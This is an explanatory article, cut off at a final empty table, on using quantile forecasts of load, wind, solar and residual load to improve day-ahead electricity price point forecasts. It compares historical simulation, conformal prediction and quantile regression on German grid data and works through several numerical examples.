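# Using probabilistic forecasts of input variables to improve a point forecast: quantile regression, historical simulation and other methods

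## Why uncertainty in an input can change a point forecast

Many forecasting models use other forecasts as inputs. A model of tomorrow's electricity price uses forecasts of tomorrow's demand and wind and solar generation. Similarly, a model of electricity demand uses a temperature forecast, and a model of wind power uses a wind speed forecast. An *input forecast* is a forecast of a variable that another forecasting model uses, and the *downstream forecast* is the one that model produces.

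An input forecast is usually a *point forecast*, a single number such as 50 gigawatts (GW) of demand at noon. A *quantile forecast* is a value that the outcome has a stated forecast probability of falling below. For example, a 90% quantile of 54 GW means that demand is forecast to have a 90% chance of staying below 54 GW. Quantile forecasts at many probabilities together describe a whole distribution. A modeller who ignores that distribution and uses one number for each uncertain input gets a *plug-in forecast*.

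Plug-in forecasts are the norm in energy forecasting. Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Load, Solar and Wind for Electricity Price Forecasting*, write that to their knowledge earlier price models had used only point forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) found only a handful of papers on demand in streets and neighbourhoods that used weather forecasts as inputs, and those papers used point forecasts.

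When the downstream quantity is a linear function of the input and the input forecast is unbiased, uncertainty about the input widens the uncertainty around the downstream forecast but doesn't move its centre. In other cases, the best point forecast can also change, sometimes by a lot. The size of the change depends partly on how "best" is defined.

### What a point forecast aims at

Suppose a forecaster knows the full distribution of an outcome *Y* and must name one number *c*. The average squared error splits into two parts:

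E[(*Y* − *c*)²] = Var(*Y*) + (E[*Y*] − *c*)²

Here E[·] is the average over the distribution and Var is the variance. The first part does not depend on *c*, and the second is zero when *c* equals the mean, so the mean minimises expected squared error. For absolute error, raising *c* by a small step increases the error by that step for every outcome below *c* and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above. These effects balance when half the probability lies on each side of *c*, so the median minimises expected absolute error.

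The best point forecast depends on the measure of accuracy. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and forecasts of the mean do best on it. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, and forecasts of the median do best on it. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides the size of each error by the actual value before averaging, so an error of a given size counts for more when the outcome is low, and the best forecast generally lies below the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that this forecast is the median of a second distribution, made by dividing the original density by the outcome and rescaling. MAPE requires strictly positive outcomes, so it suits electricity demand but not electricity prices, which can drop to zero or below.

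A simulation in the same paper illustrates how much the choice matters. Gneiting generated a very volatile asset price and compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. One knew the process behind the data and always forecast the true mean. Another always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, 5.07, well below the 7.61 for the constant 0.05. But the constant 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price had a skewed distribution whose median was less than half its mean. If the informed forecaster had forecast the median instead, its absolute error would have fallen to 0.86.

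Uniejewski and Ziel use RMSE as their main measure because they consider the mean to be the usual quantity of interest in electricity markets, and they also report MAE. The choice matters when assessing the effect of input uncertainty, since a plug-in forecast can be flawed under one measure but not the other.

### The plug-in error

Let *X* be the uncertain input, with mean μ, and let *f* be the function that turns the actual input into the downstream quantity. The plug-in forecast is *f*(μ), while the mean of the downstream quantity is E[*f*(*X*)]. When *f* is a straight line, the two are equal because the effects of deviations above and below μ cancel on average. When *f* curves upwards, equal deviations above and below μ raise the result on average, so the plug-in forecast is too low. When *f* curves downwards, the plug-in forecast is too high.

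A second-order expansion around μ gives the approximate size of the gap:

*f*(*X*) ≈ *f*(μ) + *f*′(μ)(*X* − μ) + ½*f*″(μ)(*X* − μ)²

Averaging removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean average to zero, and turns the last squared deviation into the variance:

E[*f*(*X*)] ≈ *f*(μ) + ½*f*″(μ)σ²

The correction is half the curvature at the forecast times the variance of the input. Doubling the typical input error therefore quadruples it.

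For example, the power in moving air grows with the cube of its speed. At 8 metres per second the cube is 512. If the speed is equally likely to be 6 or 10, the cubes are 216 and 1,000, and their average is 608, which is 19% higher. The formula gives the same difference, since half of 6 × 8, times a variance of 4, is 96. But a turbine's power curve flattens near its maximum output, so the correction becomes negative there. Phipps, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts*, describe the dependence of wind power on weather as non-linear and bounded.

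The price of electricity can follow a much sharper curve. The relevant input is the *residual load*, which is demand minus wind and solar generation, or what the other power stations must supply. If those stations are used in order of cost, cheapest first, the price follows the cost of the last one needed. The line through these costs, called the merit order curve, tends to be flat where many similar plants compete and steep where only expensive ones remain. Uniejewski and Ziel draw a curve of this kind on which a residual load of exactly 30 GW gives a price of 92 euros per megawatt-hour (EUR/MWh). When they spread the residual load in a distribution centred around 30 GW and average the resulting prices, they get about 122.44 EUR/MWh, a third more. The whole difference comes from putting one number into the curve instead of a distribution, not from a wrong load forecast. Uniejewski and Ziel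 chose the curve and the distribution to illustrate the effect, so the difference doesn't measure how large the error is in the German market.

The correction is negligible if forecasters already predict the input almost perfectly, even when the response to it is strongly curved, or if the input is very uncertain but hardly matters. Temperature, for example, can matter a lot in one load forecast and hardly at all in another. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* describes one study of local transformers in which temperature accounted for about half the variation in demand, and another in which adding temperature did not improve short-term accuracy or made it worse.

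### A worked example

A simplified supply curve has two straight pieces. The price is 40 EUR/MWh for any load up to 50 GW and rises by 10 EUR/MWh for each GW above that. The load forecast is 50 GW, so the plug-in price is 40 EUR/MWh.

If the load forecast is wrong by 4 GW, with too high and too low equally likely, the load is either 46 GW, which gives a price of 40 EUR/MWh, or 54 GW, which gives 80, so the expected price is 60. If the error is only 1 GW either way, the price is either 40 or 50 and the expected price is 45. The point forecast of load is the same in both cases, but the best forecast of the mean price differs by 15 EUR/MWh.

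The approximation with *f*″ fails here because the curve is straight on both sides of the corner and its curvature is undefined at the corner. Direct averaging still works. In the uncertain case, the load exceeds 50 GW by 4 GW half the time, which gives the extra ½ × 4 × 10 = 20. At a corner, the correction grows in proportion to the input error rather than to its square, so small input errors matter relatively more than on a smooth curve.

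Using a distribution of load may not reduce the average absolute error, which is lowest when the forecast is the median price. If the price depends only on load and never falls as load rises, the price at the median load is the median price, because half of the possible loads lie below the median and give prices no higher than the price there. A plug-in forecast that uses the median load is therefore already a median forecast of the price. In the uncertain case, the plug-in forecast of 40 and the true mean of 60 both have an average absolute error of 20. The plug-in forecast has a lower average percentage error, at 25% against 37.5%. With several uncertain inputs, or other sources of noise in the price, the price at the median inputs is no longer exactly the median price, and using a distribution can reduce the average absolute error too.

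### Training on forecasts and training on actual values

A model that receives one number per input can still avoid this problem if it is fitted to past load forecasts, which are also in the records, instead of actual loads. It then learns directly how prices turned out after each forecast.

In diet research, reported salt intake is a poor measure of true intake because people misreport what they eat. But someone predicting the next patient's blood pressure will have only a report of that patient's intake, so they can relate blood pressure directly to reported intake. Spicker, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023), drawing on earlier statistical work, note in *Challenges for Predictive Modeling with Neural Network Techniques using Error-Prone Dietary Intake Data* that a reported value is an error-free measurement of itself. Similarly, a forecasting model fitted by least squares to past input forecasts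 estimates E[*y* | input forecast], the average outcome given the forecast. This average already includes the effect of errors in the input forecasts.

In the earlier example, the forecast is off by 4 GW in either direction every day. After forecasts of 50 GW, the price was 40 half the time and 80 the other half. A flexible model that receives only the number 50 learns to predict 60. This prediction already accounts for the constant error distribution, so a modeller would gain nothing by adding that distribution as an input.

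Spicker and colleagues attach two conditions. First, the model must be flexible enough, because the outcome's relation to the forecast can have a different shape from its relation to the true value. In the example, the price as a function of the actual load changes slope once, at 50 GW. The average price as a function of the forecast load changes slope twice. It is flat up to 46 GW, rises by 5 per GW between 46 and 54, and rises by 10 per GW above that. A model that kept the original shape would fit the records badly. Second, the errors must have the same distribution in training and in use. If a better weather model cut the load error from 4 GW to 1, a price model trained on the old records would still predict 60 where the expected price is now 45.

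Training on forecasts also corrects for their bias, even when the model is linear. Suppose the load averages 48 GW when the forecast is 50 GW. If a linear model is fitted to actual loads and then given the forecast as input, its output will reflect a load that is 2 GW too high on average. Fitting the model to past forecasts instead corrects for this difference.

Such a model makes the same prediction for two days with the same input forecast, even if the uncertainty differs. Suppose half of the days with a forecast of 50 GW are calm, with errors of 1 GW either way, and half are uncertain, with errors of 4 GW either way. The average price is 45 on the calm days and 60 on the uncertain ones, so the flexible model predicts 52.5 for all of them, which is too high for the calm days and too low for the others. A model that also received each day's distribution could predict the correct average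 for each group.

| Price model | Calm days | Uncertain days | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on actual loads, plug-in | 40 | 40 | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| Flexible, trained on load forecasts | 52.5 | 52.5 | 16.4 | 13.75 |
| Flexible, also given the day's distribution | 45 | 60 | 14.6 | 12.5 |

Changing the training data accounts for more than two thirds of the total reduction in RMSE, before any distribution is used. MAE rises at first because all three models estimate the mean, while 40 is a median on both kinds of day.

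So for a flexible model trained on past forecasts, a distribution adds information only if it varies from day to day in ways that cannot be inferred from the other inputs. If the uncertain days all fell in winter, a model with the month among its inputs would learn to distinguish them by the month. If the distribution always widened when the forecast was high, the model could infer the width from the forecast itself.

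A model trained on actual input values does not correct for errors in the forecasts it later receives. Meteorologists call this approach the perfect prognostic method. It relates the outcome to observed weather, then applies that relation to a weather model's output as though the output were perfect (American Meteorological Society glossary, *Perfect prognostic*). The alternative, model output statistics, relates the outcome to the weather model's output from the start.

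Phipps and colleagues use perfect prognosis, fitting their wind power models to actual historical weather, to capture the real relationship between weather and power without the bias that fitting to old weather forecasts could introduce. This practice becomes misleading when actual values also replace forecasts in the test. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* reports that the vast majority of the papers it covers use observed weather in this way, and that their stated accuracies are probably too optimistic. Such a test contains no input uncertainty, so it cannot measure how much handling that uncertainty would improve the forecast.

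### Two ways to use a distribution

One route is to give the downstream model quantile forecasts as extra inputs. Uniejewski and Ziel start from an existing linear price model, which already contains the point forecasts, and add terms:

price = base model + Σ β × (quantile forecast)

The sum runs over the chosen variables and probability levels, with 5 to 201 levels for each variable. Every quantile has its own coefficient β, estimated from past days. The public German data contain only point forecasts, so the quantiles must first be built from past forecasts and outcomes, either by historical simulation, which adds past errors to today's forecast, or by regression.

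A linear model can use such inputs to reproduce an effect of curvature. On the days with a load forecast of 50 GW, the 90% quantile is 51 GW when the day is calm and 54 GW when it is uncertain. The linear formula 40 + 5 × (quantile − 50) then gives 45 and 60, the correct expected prices. This formula works only for that one load forecast, but a regression on many quantiles has more flexibility to fit the others. The modeller does not have to specify the supply curve, but needs a long record of past quantile forecasts made in a consistent way.

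However, extra inputs may improve a forecast because the quantiles contain information about the day's uncertainty, or only because they let an inflexible model fit non-linear relationships it could not fit before. Uniejewski and Ziel allow for this by also testing non-linear transformations of the point forecasts, which contain no information about forecast errors.

The other route is to run the downstream model on many scenarios and average the results. Weather services provide the scenarios in the form of an *ensemble*. They run a weather model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere completely and small initial errors grow. Each resulting scenario is a *member*. With *M* members *x*₁ to *x*_M, the average

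(1/*M*) × [*f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*_M)]

approximates E[*f*(*X*)] directly. The order of operations matters. Averaging the members first and running the model once gives *f* of the average, which is the plug-in forecast again. For electricity demand, where *Probabilistic load forecasting using post-processed weather ensemble predictions* warns that the relation with weather cannot be assumed to be linear, the two orders can give different answers. For a model that is linear in the weather they cannot. Phipps and colleagues use both a linear regression and a random forest, a non-linear method that averages many decision trees. With the regression, the average of the separate wind power forecasts equals the forecast from the average weather, and the ensemble can contribute only a spread.

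Averaging over scenarios suits a model trained on actual values, because *f* should describe how the outcome responds to the weather that occurs. A model trained on forecasts already reflects the typical forecast error, so running it on scenarios counts some of the uncertainty twice. In the example, if the mixture of calm and uncertain days is the same at every level of the load forecast, the model trained on forecasts predicts 47.5 for a load of 49 GW and 57.5 for 51 GW. Averaging these on a calm day gives 52.5 instead of 45.

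The scenarios must also have the right spread. Phipps and colleagues note that weather ensembles are typically biased and too narrow. A narrow ensemble makes the correction for curvature too small, and a biased one shifts the downstream forecast even where the response is a straight line. Meteorologists therefore often adjust ensembles to agree better with past observations. This is a form of *calibration*, a word also used for the goal, which is for stated probabilities to match observed frequencies.

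### Scoring a distribution

Phipps and colleagues judge the whole set of wind power forecasts, not its average. That requires a different kind of measure.

*Pinball loss* scores a single quantile forecast. For a quantile *q* at probability τ, the loss is τ × (*y* − *q*) when the outcome *y* is above *q*, and (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) when it is below. At τ = 0.9, an outcome one unit above the quantile adds nine times as much loss as an outcome one unit below, so the true 90% quantile gives the lowest expected loss. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error.

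The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) evaluates the entire forecast distribution. For each possible value, it compares the forecast probability that the outcome lies below that value with what happened (0 for values below the outcome, 1 from the outcome upwards), then adds up the squared differences. Uniejewski and Ziel approximate it by summing pinball losses over 201 quantiles. For an ensemble, it equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number forecast the CRPS is the absolute error.

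A forecast's CRPS can improve without making the point forecast better. On the uncertain days in the example, the price is either 40 or 80. A forecast that gives each price equal probability has a CRPS of 10 whichever occurs, while a forecast of exactly 60 has a CRPS of 20. Both forecasts have a mean of 60, so using the mean as the point forecast gives the same RMSE.

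## German load, wind and solar: turning point forecasts into quantiles

Germany's transmission system operators, which run the high-voltage grid, forecast the next day's load, wind generation and solar generation. ENTSO-E, the association of European operators, publishes these forecasts and the actual values on its Transparency Platform. Uniejewski and Ziel used these records to make quantiles for five hourly series covering 2015 to 2023: load, solar, wind (onshore plus offshore), renewable generation (solar plus wind) and residual load.

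They compare three methods of turning point forecasts into quantiles, which forecasters call *postprocessing*. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) notes that postprocessing requires past forecasts of outcomes the model was not trained on, but no access to the model. That suits the German data, because the operators do not publish their forecasting methods, according to Kazmi and Tao's *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts* (2022).

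Uniejewski and Ziel forecast prices for day *d* at the start of day *d* − 1. At that point the operators' forecasts for both days are available, but actual values only go up to day *d* − 2, so for a Wednesday the newest usable error is Monday's. They therefore estimate the quantiles for day *d* from the 363 days from *d* − 364 to *d* − 2, a window that moves forward one day at a time. Since the data begin on 1 January 2015, the first quantiles are for 31 December 2015.

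### Three methods applied to five past days

Suppose the record for noon contains only five days, with load in GW:

| Forecast | Actual | Error (actual − forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 43 | +3 |
| 45 | 46 | +1 |
| 50 | 52 | +2 |
| 55 | 54 | −1 |
| 60 | 65 | +5 |

*Historical simulation* (HS) adds a quantile of the past errors to the new point forecast *x̂*:

*q*(τ) = *x̂* + (τ quantile of past errors)

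In order, the errors are −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. By the usual convention, the τ quantile is the smallest error e such that at least a fraction τ of the errors are less than or equal to e. The 10% quantile is therefore −1 and the 90% quantile is +5. If tomorrow's forecast is 60 GW, HS gives a 10% quantile of 59 GW and a 90% quantile of 65 GW. The median error is +2, so HS puts the median at 62 GW, which corrects for the forecasts in this record being too low on average.

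*Conformal prediction* (CP) ignores the signs of the errors and uses only their sizes. Uniejewski (2023), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, gives the formula as

*q*(τ) = *x̂* ± (|2τ − 1| quantile of the absolute errors)

with a minus sign below the median and a plus sign above it. For both the 10% and the 90% quantile, |2τ − 1| is 0.8. The sizes in order are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and their 80% quantile is 3, so a forecast of 60 gives 57 and 63.

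This 80% interval has the right coverage over the five days, since four of the five errors are no larger than 3 GW. But the one miss lies above the interval and none lies below, so 57 and 63 GW are poor estimates of the 10% and 90% quantiles. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) state in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* that CP gives quantiles only if the errors are symmetric.

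*Quantile regression* (QR) fits a straight line for each quantile:

*q*(τ) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ) × *x̂*

The coefficients minimise the total pinball loss over the past days. For a single number, minimising this loss gives an ordinary sample quantile, just as minimising absolute error gives the median. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the minimisation from a single number to a linear model and called the results "regression quantiles". The special case τ = 0.5, which minimises absolute errors, is much older. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces it to the eighteenth century, but knows of nobody before the 1970s who saw a use for the other quantiles.

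For the five days, the 90% line is 1.1*x̂* − 1. It passes through the first and last points, and the other three lie below it. The 10% line is 0.8*x̂* + 10. It passes through the second and fourth points, and the others lie above it. A forecast of 60 gives a 10% quantile of 58 and a 90% quantile of 65.

The methods differ more clearly when applied to two different forecasts:

| Method | Forecast 45: 10% and 90% quantiles | Forecast 60: 10% and 90% quantiles |
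|---|---|---|
| HS | 44 and 50 | 59 and 65 |
| CP | 42 and 48 | 57 and 63 |
| QR | 46 and 48.5 | 58 and 65 |

With HS and CP, the gap between the two quantiles is 6 GW for every forecast, because *x̂* only shifts the distribution. With QR, the gap is 0.3*x̂* − 11, which is 2.5 GW at a forecast of 45 GW and 7 GW at 60 GW. The two QR slopes differ because the errors in this record happen to be more scattered at high loads.

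HS is QR with β₁ fixed at 1. Only the intercept is then estimated, and the intercept that minimises the pinball loss is the τ quantile of the past errors. QR can therefore never fit the past days worse than HS, but it can still forecast worse, because a slope estimated from few or unusual days may not hold the next day.

### Every hour and every quantile

Uniejewski and Ziel fit each hour of the day separately, so the quantiles for noon come only from past noons. Their densest grid has 201 probability levels, running from 0.5% to 99.5% in steps of 0.5%, plus about 0.14% and 99.86% to represent the minimum and maximum. QR needs a new fit for each hour and level, or 4,824 fits per series per day. Over the eight years, load alone requires about 14 million regressions.

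A grid much denser than this would add little. The 363 past errors divide the probability scale into steps of about 0.28%. The next grid Uniejewski and Ziel consider has 401 levels, spaced 0.25% apart, so some neighbouring levels would give the same quantile.

The outermost quantiles also depend on very little data. In HS, the lowest quantile is the point forecast plus the most negative error of the past year, so one unusual day can determine it for a year. Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts*, found an hour in 2018 in which the archived German load forecast was 20.4 GW too high. With that hour in the one-year window, HS would put the lowest load quantile for the same time of day at least 20.4 GW below the forecast.

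QR has a similar weakness. Koenker explains that a fitted line with two coefficients normally passes through two of the past points, and that the share of points below it is close to τ. With 363 days, 325 or 326 points lie below the 90% line. At the lowest level, no points lie below the line, and the two days on it determine it.

QR fits each quantile level separately, so the quantiles can come out in the wrong order. In the five-day example, a forecast of 35 GW gives a 10% quantile of 38 GW and a 90% quantile of 37.5 GW, which is impossible. This *quantile crossing* can occur even when the estimation is exact, as it is in the example, because any two lines with different slopes meet somewhere. Uniejewski and Ziel instead attribute crossing to numerical inefficiency in the estimation. It is most likely between neighbouring levels, whose lines lie close together, and at forecasts outside the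 range of the past data.

They fix this by sorting the values for each day and hour, so that the lowest value goes to the lowest level. In the example, the 10% quantile becomes 37.5 and the 90% quantile becomes 38. Sorting never worsens the score. If the quantiles at levels τ₁ < τ₂ have crossed values *a* > *b*, exchanging them lowers the total pinball loss by (τ₂ − τ₁)(*a* − *b*), whatever the outcome. In the example, the loss falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

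All of the formulas can produce negative values for generation. If the wind forecast is 1 GW and the 5% quantile of past errors is −3 GW, HS gives a 5% quantile of −2 GW. Uniejewski and Ziel replace such values with zero for every variable that cannot be negative. Residual load can be negative, since wind and solar generation may exceed demand.

Solar power needs one more rule because of the seasons. At six in the morning, panels may produce power in June but none in December. HS would add errors from summer mornings to a December forecast of zero, giving some probability of solar power when it is dark. To avoid this, Uniejewski and Ziel make no solar quantiles for hours in which the point forecast is zero. Their price models also leave out the solar point forecast for any hour of the day at which more than a quarter of the values in the estimation window are zero.

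### Why residual load gets its own quantiles

Subtracting the wind and solar forecasts from the load forecast gives a point forecast of residual load, but the same subtraction does not work for quantiles.

Suppose the errors in load and in renewable generation are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 GW. The error in residual load then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 GW, and its 90% quantile is 6.4 GW above the forecast. The 90% quantiles of load and renewables are 3.8 and 5.1 GW above their forecasts. Subtracting the renewables quantile from the load quantile gives a value 1.3 GW below the residual load forecast, which is roughly the 40% quantile of residual load.

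Subtracting the 10% quantile of renewables from the 90% quantile of load overestimates the 90% quantile of residual load. The result is 9.0 GW above the forecast, a level that residual load stays below 96% of the time. The calculation would be correct only if unusually high load and unusually low renewable generation always occurred together, and they seldom do if load and generation are independent.

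The right answer depends on how the errors move together, and the separate quantiles don't include that information. Uniejewski and Ziel therefore treat residual load as a single series. They subtract renewables from load in both the forecasts and the actual values, then apply HS, CP or QR to the result. If load and renewables were both 2 GW above forecast in some past hour, the residual load error for that hour is zero, so the data already reflect the offset. They treat total renewable generation the same way.

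### How accurate the quantiles were

The slides for a conference talk on the study (Uniejewski and Ziel, 2025, *Probabilistic Forecasts of load and RES for Electricity Price Forecasting*) give the CRPS for all three methods.

| Series | QR | HS | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 0.6103 | 0.6275 | 0.7730 |
| Solar | 0.1301 | 0.1329 | 0.1331 |
| Wind | 0.4160 | 0.4286 | 0.4296 |
| Renewables | 0.4676 | 0.4744 | 0.4755 |
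| Residual load | 0.7869 | 0.7954 | 0.9071 |

The table has no units, but the values look like average pinball losses in GW, without the factor of 2 in the definition of the CRPS, which Lipiecki and colleagues note is usually omitted. Möbius and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.15 GW for German load errors from 2016 to 2019. A correct normal distribution with that standard deviation would score 0.61 on this scale. Doubling a score makes it comparable with an absolute error.

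QR has the lowest score for every series, and all its advantages over HS and CP are significant at the 1% level. But it improves on HS by only 2.9% for wind, 2.7% for load, 2.1% for solar, 1.4% for total renewables and 1.1% for residual load. CP does almost as well as HS on solar, wind and total renewables, but its score is 23% higher on load and 14% higher on residual load.

CP probably performs poorly because the load forecasts are biased. Kazmi and Tao calculated that German load exceeded its forecast by an average of 2,082 megawatts (MW), compared with a mean absolute error of 2,436 MW. The average error was only −77 MW for wind and 0.6 MW for solar. CP keeps the distribution centred on the biased load forecast, whereas HS and QR both move the centre. The bias also widens CP's intervals by enlarging the absolute errors. Residual load has the same problem because it is calculated from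 load.

Kazmi and Tao suspect that a bias this large reflects a data problem, because operators are unlikely to repeat such an error for years. Möbius and colleagues found a bias in the same direction for 2016 to 2019, but it was smaller, at 881 MW. Price forecasts also suggest that CP itself is not the cause. When Lipiecki and colleagues applied both methods to point forecasts of German electricity prices, CP scored only 1% to 5% worse than QR in each of four test periods.

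Uniejewski and Ziel attribute QR's lead over HS to interval width. QR intervals widen when the forecast level rises, while HS and CP intervals keep nearly the same width from day to day. HS intervals change width only because the window moves each day, replacing one old error with a new one.

Kazmi and Tao's data support the idea that errors grow with the level. Across 16 European countries, each additional GW of wind generation came with about 100 MW more forecast error, compared with 82 MW for solar and 25 MW for load. QR also gained most over HS for wind. But it gained almost as much for load, where errors grow far more slowly, so changing width may not fully explain the gains.

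QR can also correct a bias that varies with the level of the forecast. Möbius and colleagues found that German load forecasts were too low on weekdays and too high at weekends, especially on Saturdays. HS can't correct both biases because it adds the same errors to weekday and weekend forecasts. Load is usually lower at weekends, so a QR line with a slope above 1 can raise weekday forecasts and lower weekend forecasts, even though the day of the week is not an input.

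Neither method can adjust quickly when the bias changes. In the data of Möbius and colleagues, the average load error was 1,555 MW in 2016 and 447 MW in 2017. In January 2017, a year-long window still consisted mostly of 2016 errors, so HS would have raised the centre of the load distribution by roughly 1.5 GW, about three times the correction needed for 2017.

Uniejewski and Ziel call the QR forecasts well calibrated, but a low CRPS alone doesn't establish that. The score combines calibration and width, so it doesn't show whether, for example, 90% of outcomes fell below the 90% quantile. In earlier work on prices, Uniejewski observed that QR intervals tend to be too narrow when the regression combines several point forecasts, but the regressions for load, wind and solar each use only one.

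### Data and computing time

All three methods need past hourly point forecasts and the matching actual values. HS then only has to sort the errors, and CP only has to sort their absolute values. QR has to solve a small optimisation problem for every quantile and hour. Lipiecki and colleagues produced 99 quantiles of the electricity price for every hour of a four-and-a-half-year test, using four window lengths. On a 64-core server, QR took 10 to 15 minutes and CP took 10 to 15 seconds. Making the point forecasts had taken two and a half to three hours.

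A reliable archive is harder to find. Möbius and colleagues found that four years of German data had no load forecast for 1,105 hours, about 3% of the total. They filled each gap with the average of the values one week earlier and one week later. This works in a historical study, but a forecaster working in real time wouldn't have the later value yet. Kazmi and Tao lost between 5% and 10% of the wind and solar values, depending on the country, partly because downloads failed.

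The archived forecasts may also differ from those the operators originally issued. Lipiecki and colleagues compared the platform's German wind and solar forecasts for 2015 to 2017 with the data an earlier study had taken from the same platform. The median difference was 372 MW, about 3% of typical renewable generation, and the largest was 6,388 MW. Postprocessing treats the gap between archived forecast and outcome as the operators' error, so a later revision of the archive changes the quantiles even if the original forecasts were sound.

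## German electricity prices: what quantile inputs gained

Uniejewski and Ziel used these quantiles to forecast Germany's day-ahead electricity prices. An auction sets these prices for all 24 hours of the next day. Traders submit binding bids by noon, and the price for each hour is where the combined supply and demand curves cross (Ben Amor and Ziel, 2025, *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*).

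Uniejewski and Ziel first forecast German electricity prices using only the grid operators' point forecasts of load, wind and solar, and then added quantiles. In the more accurate of their two price models, QR quantiles of residual load reduced RMSE by 5.9%, while HS and CP quantiles made almost no difference.

### Two linear price models

The smaller price model, called Expert, has 20 variables. The larger one, the high-dimensional linear model (HLM), has 205.

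| Variables | Expert | HLM |
|---|---|---|
| Past prices | 4: same hour 1, 2 and 7 days earlier, and the last hour of the previous day | 48: all hours 1 and 7 days earlier |
| Lowest and highest price of the previous day | 2 | 2 |
| Point forecasts of load, solar and wind | 3: same hour | 144: all hours of the day and of the previous day |
| Latest coal, gas, oil and carbon prices | 4 | 4 |
| Day of the week | 7 | 7 |
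| Total | 20 | 205 |

To forecast the price at 6 pm, Expert receives the wind forecast for 6 pm only. HLM also receives the forecasts for all the other hours, so it can learn, for example, whether a windy afternoon tends to lower the evening price.

Each hour of the day has its own set of coefficients. Uniejewski and Ziel re-estimate them every day from the latest 728 days, using LASSO. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise the sum of squared errors, whereas LASSO adds a penalty for large coefficients and minimises

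Σ (actual price − fitted price)² + λ × Σ |β|

If the variables are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping if it reaches zero. With a shift of 2, for example, coefficients of 5, −3 and 1.5 become 3, −1 and 0, so the third variable drops out of the model.

The largest variant of HLM needs such a penalty. It adds 201 quantiles each of load, solar and wind, bringing the total to 808 variables for only 728 days. Ordinary regression could fit those days perfectly in infinitely many ways, with no basis for choosing among them.

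Uniejewski and Ziel use cross-validation to choose the penalty weight λ, which determines how many variables stay in the model. They split the days at random into seven groups, fit the model on six and measure its error on the seventh, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. They do this for 100 values of λ and keep the best. Because the split is random, the days just before and after a test day are often used for fitting. This makes the test day easier to predict than a new day and could favour too small a penalty. The published errors do not have this problem because they come only from days after the estimation window.

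The test runs from 28 December 2017 to 31 December 2023. It covers 2,195 days, or 52,680 hourly prices.

Both models learn from past input forecasts, so their coefficients already include the average effect of errors in those forecasts, as far as a linear relationship can capture it.

### 392 variants and a control

Uniejewski and Ziel tested every combination of four choices:

- two price models, Expert and HLM
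- four kinds of added input: HS, CP and QR quantiles, and a control
- seven sets of series: load, solar, wind, total renewables or residual load alone, load with renewables, and load with solar and wind
- seven grids, with 5, 7, 11, 21, 51, 101 or 201 probability levels per series

This gives 2 × 4 × 7 × 7 = 392 variants. Every grid includes the two outermost levels, and the smallest grid adds only the 10%, 50% and 90% levels.

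The control checks whether any gain comes merely from letting a linear model bend. For each probability level τ, it adds the variable

max(today's point forecast, τ quantile of past point forecasts)

Uniejewski and Ziel name it after the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and is common in neural networks. Suppose that 80% of the past year's load forecasts for noon were below 50 GW. The control variable for the 80% level is then today's forecast or 50 GW, whichever is larger. A linear model that includes this variable can change its slope at 50 GW.

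Two such bends are enough for the simplified supply curve from the first section. When load forecasts are always wrong by 4 GW in one direction or the other, the average price after a forecast *x̂* is

40 + 5 × (max(*x̂*, 46) − 46) + 5 × (max(*x̂*, 54) − 54)

For a forecast of 50 GW, this gives 60, the correct mean. The control can therefore reproduce what a flexible model learns from point forecasts. However, it is built without comparing those forecasts with outcomes, so it cannot distinguish days with low forecast uncertainty from days with high uncertainty.

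### Errors with and without quantiles

The table shows the results for residual load with 201 levels, in EUR/MWh.

| Added inputs | Expert RMSE | HLM RMSE | HLM MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.86 | 24.17 | 13.13 |
| HS quantiles | 26.63 | 24.15 | 13.12 |
| CP quantiles | 26.64 | 24.15 | 13.11 |
| ReLU control | 25.67 | 23.93 | 12.86 |
| QR quantiles | 23.92 | 22.75 | 12.45 |

QR quantiles reduced RMSE by 10.9% in Expert and by 5.9% in HLM. HS and CP quantiles reduced it by less than 1% in Expert and by about 0.1% in HLM, so they did worse than the control, which has no information about errors. The QR quantiles of residual load were only about 1% more accurate than the HS quantiles, but the resulting price forecasts differed in accuracy by much more.

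In Expert, the control, which uses bends alone, lowers RMSE by 1.19, or 40% of the 2.94 reduction that QR achieves. In HLM, it achieves 17% of QR's reduction in RMSE but 40% of its reduction in MAE. RMSE gives more weight to large errors, so the advantage of QR quantiles over bends in HLM seems to come mostly from hours when the price forecast was far off.

QR quantiles also reduce the MAE of HLM by 5.2%, nearly as much as its RMSE. A shift in the forecast from the median price to the mean probably doesn't explain this, because such a shift can leave MAE unchanged or even raise it. LASSO also minimises squared errors, so the models without quantiles are already fitted to predict the mean. The lower MAE suggests that the quantiles help the model distinguish between days, although it doesn't show how those days differ.

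The percentages here differ from the published ones because Uniejewski and Ziel define percentage change as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two errors. This measure is close to an ordinary percentage for small changes but overstates larger reductions.

| Comparison | RMSE | Published reduction | Ordinary reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
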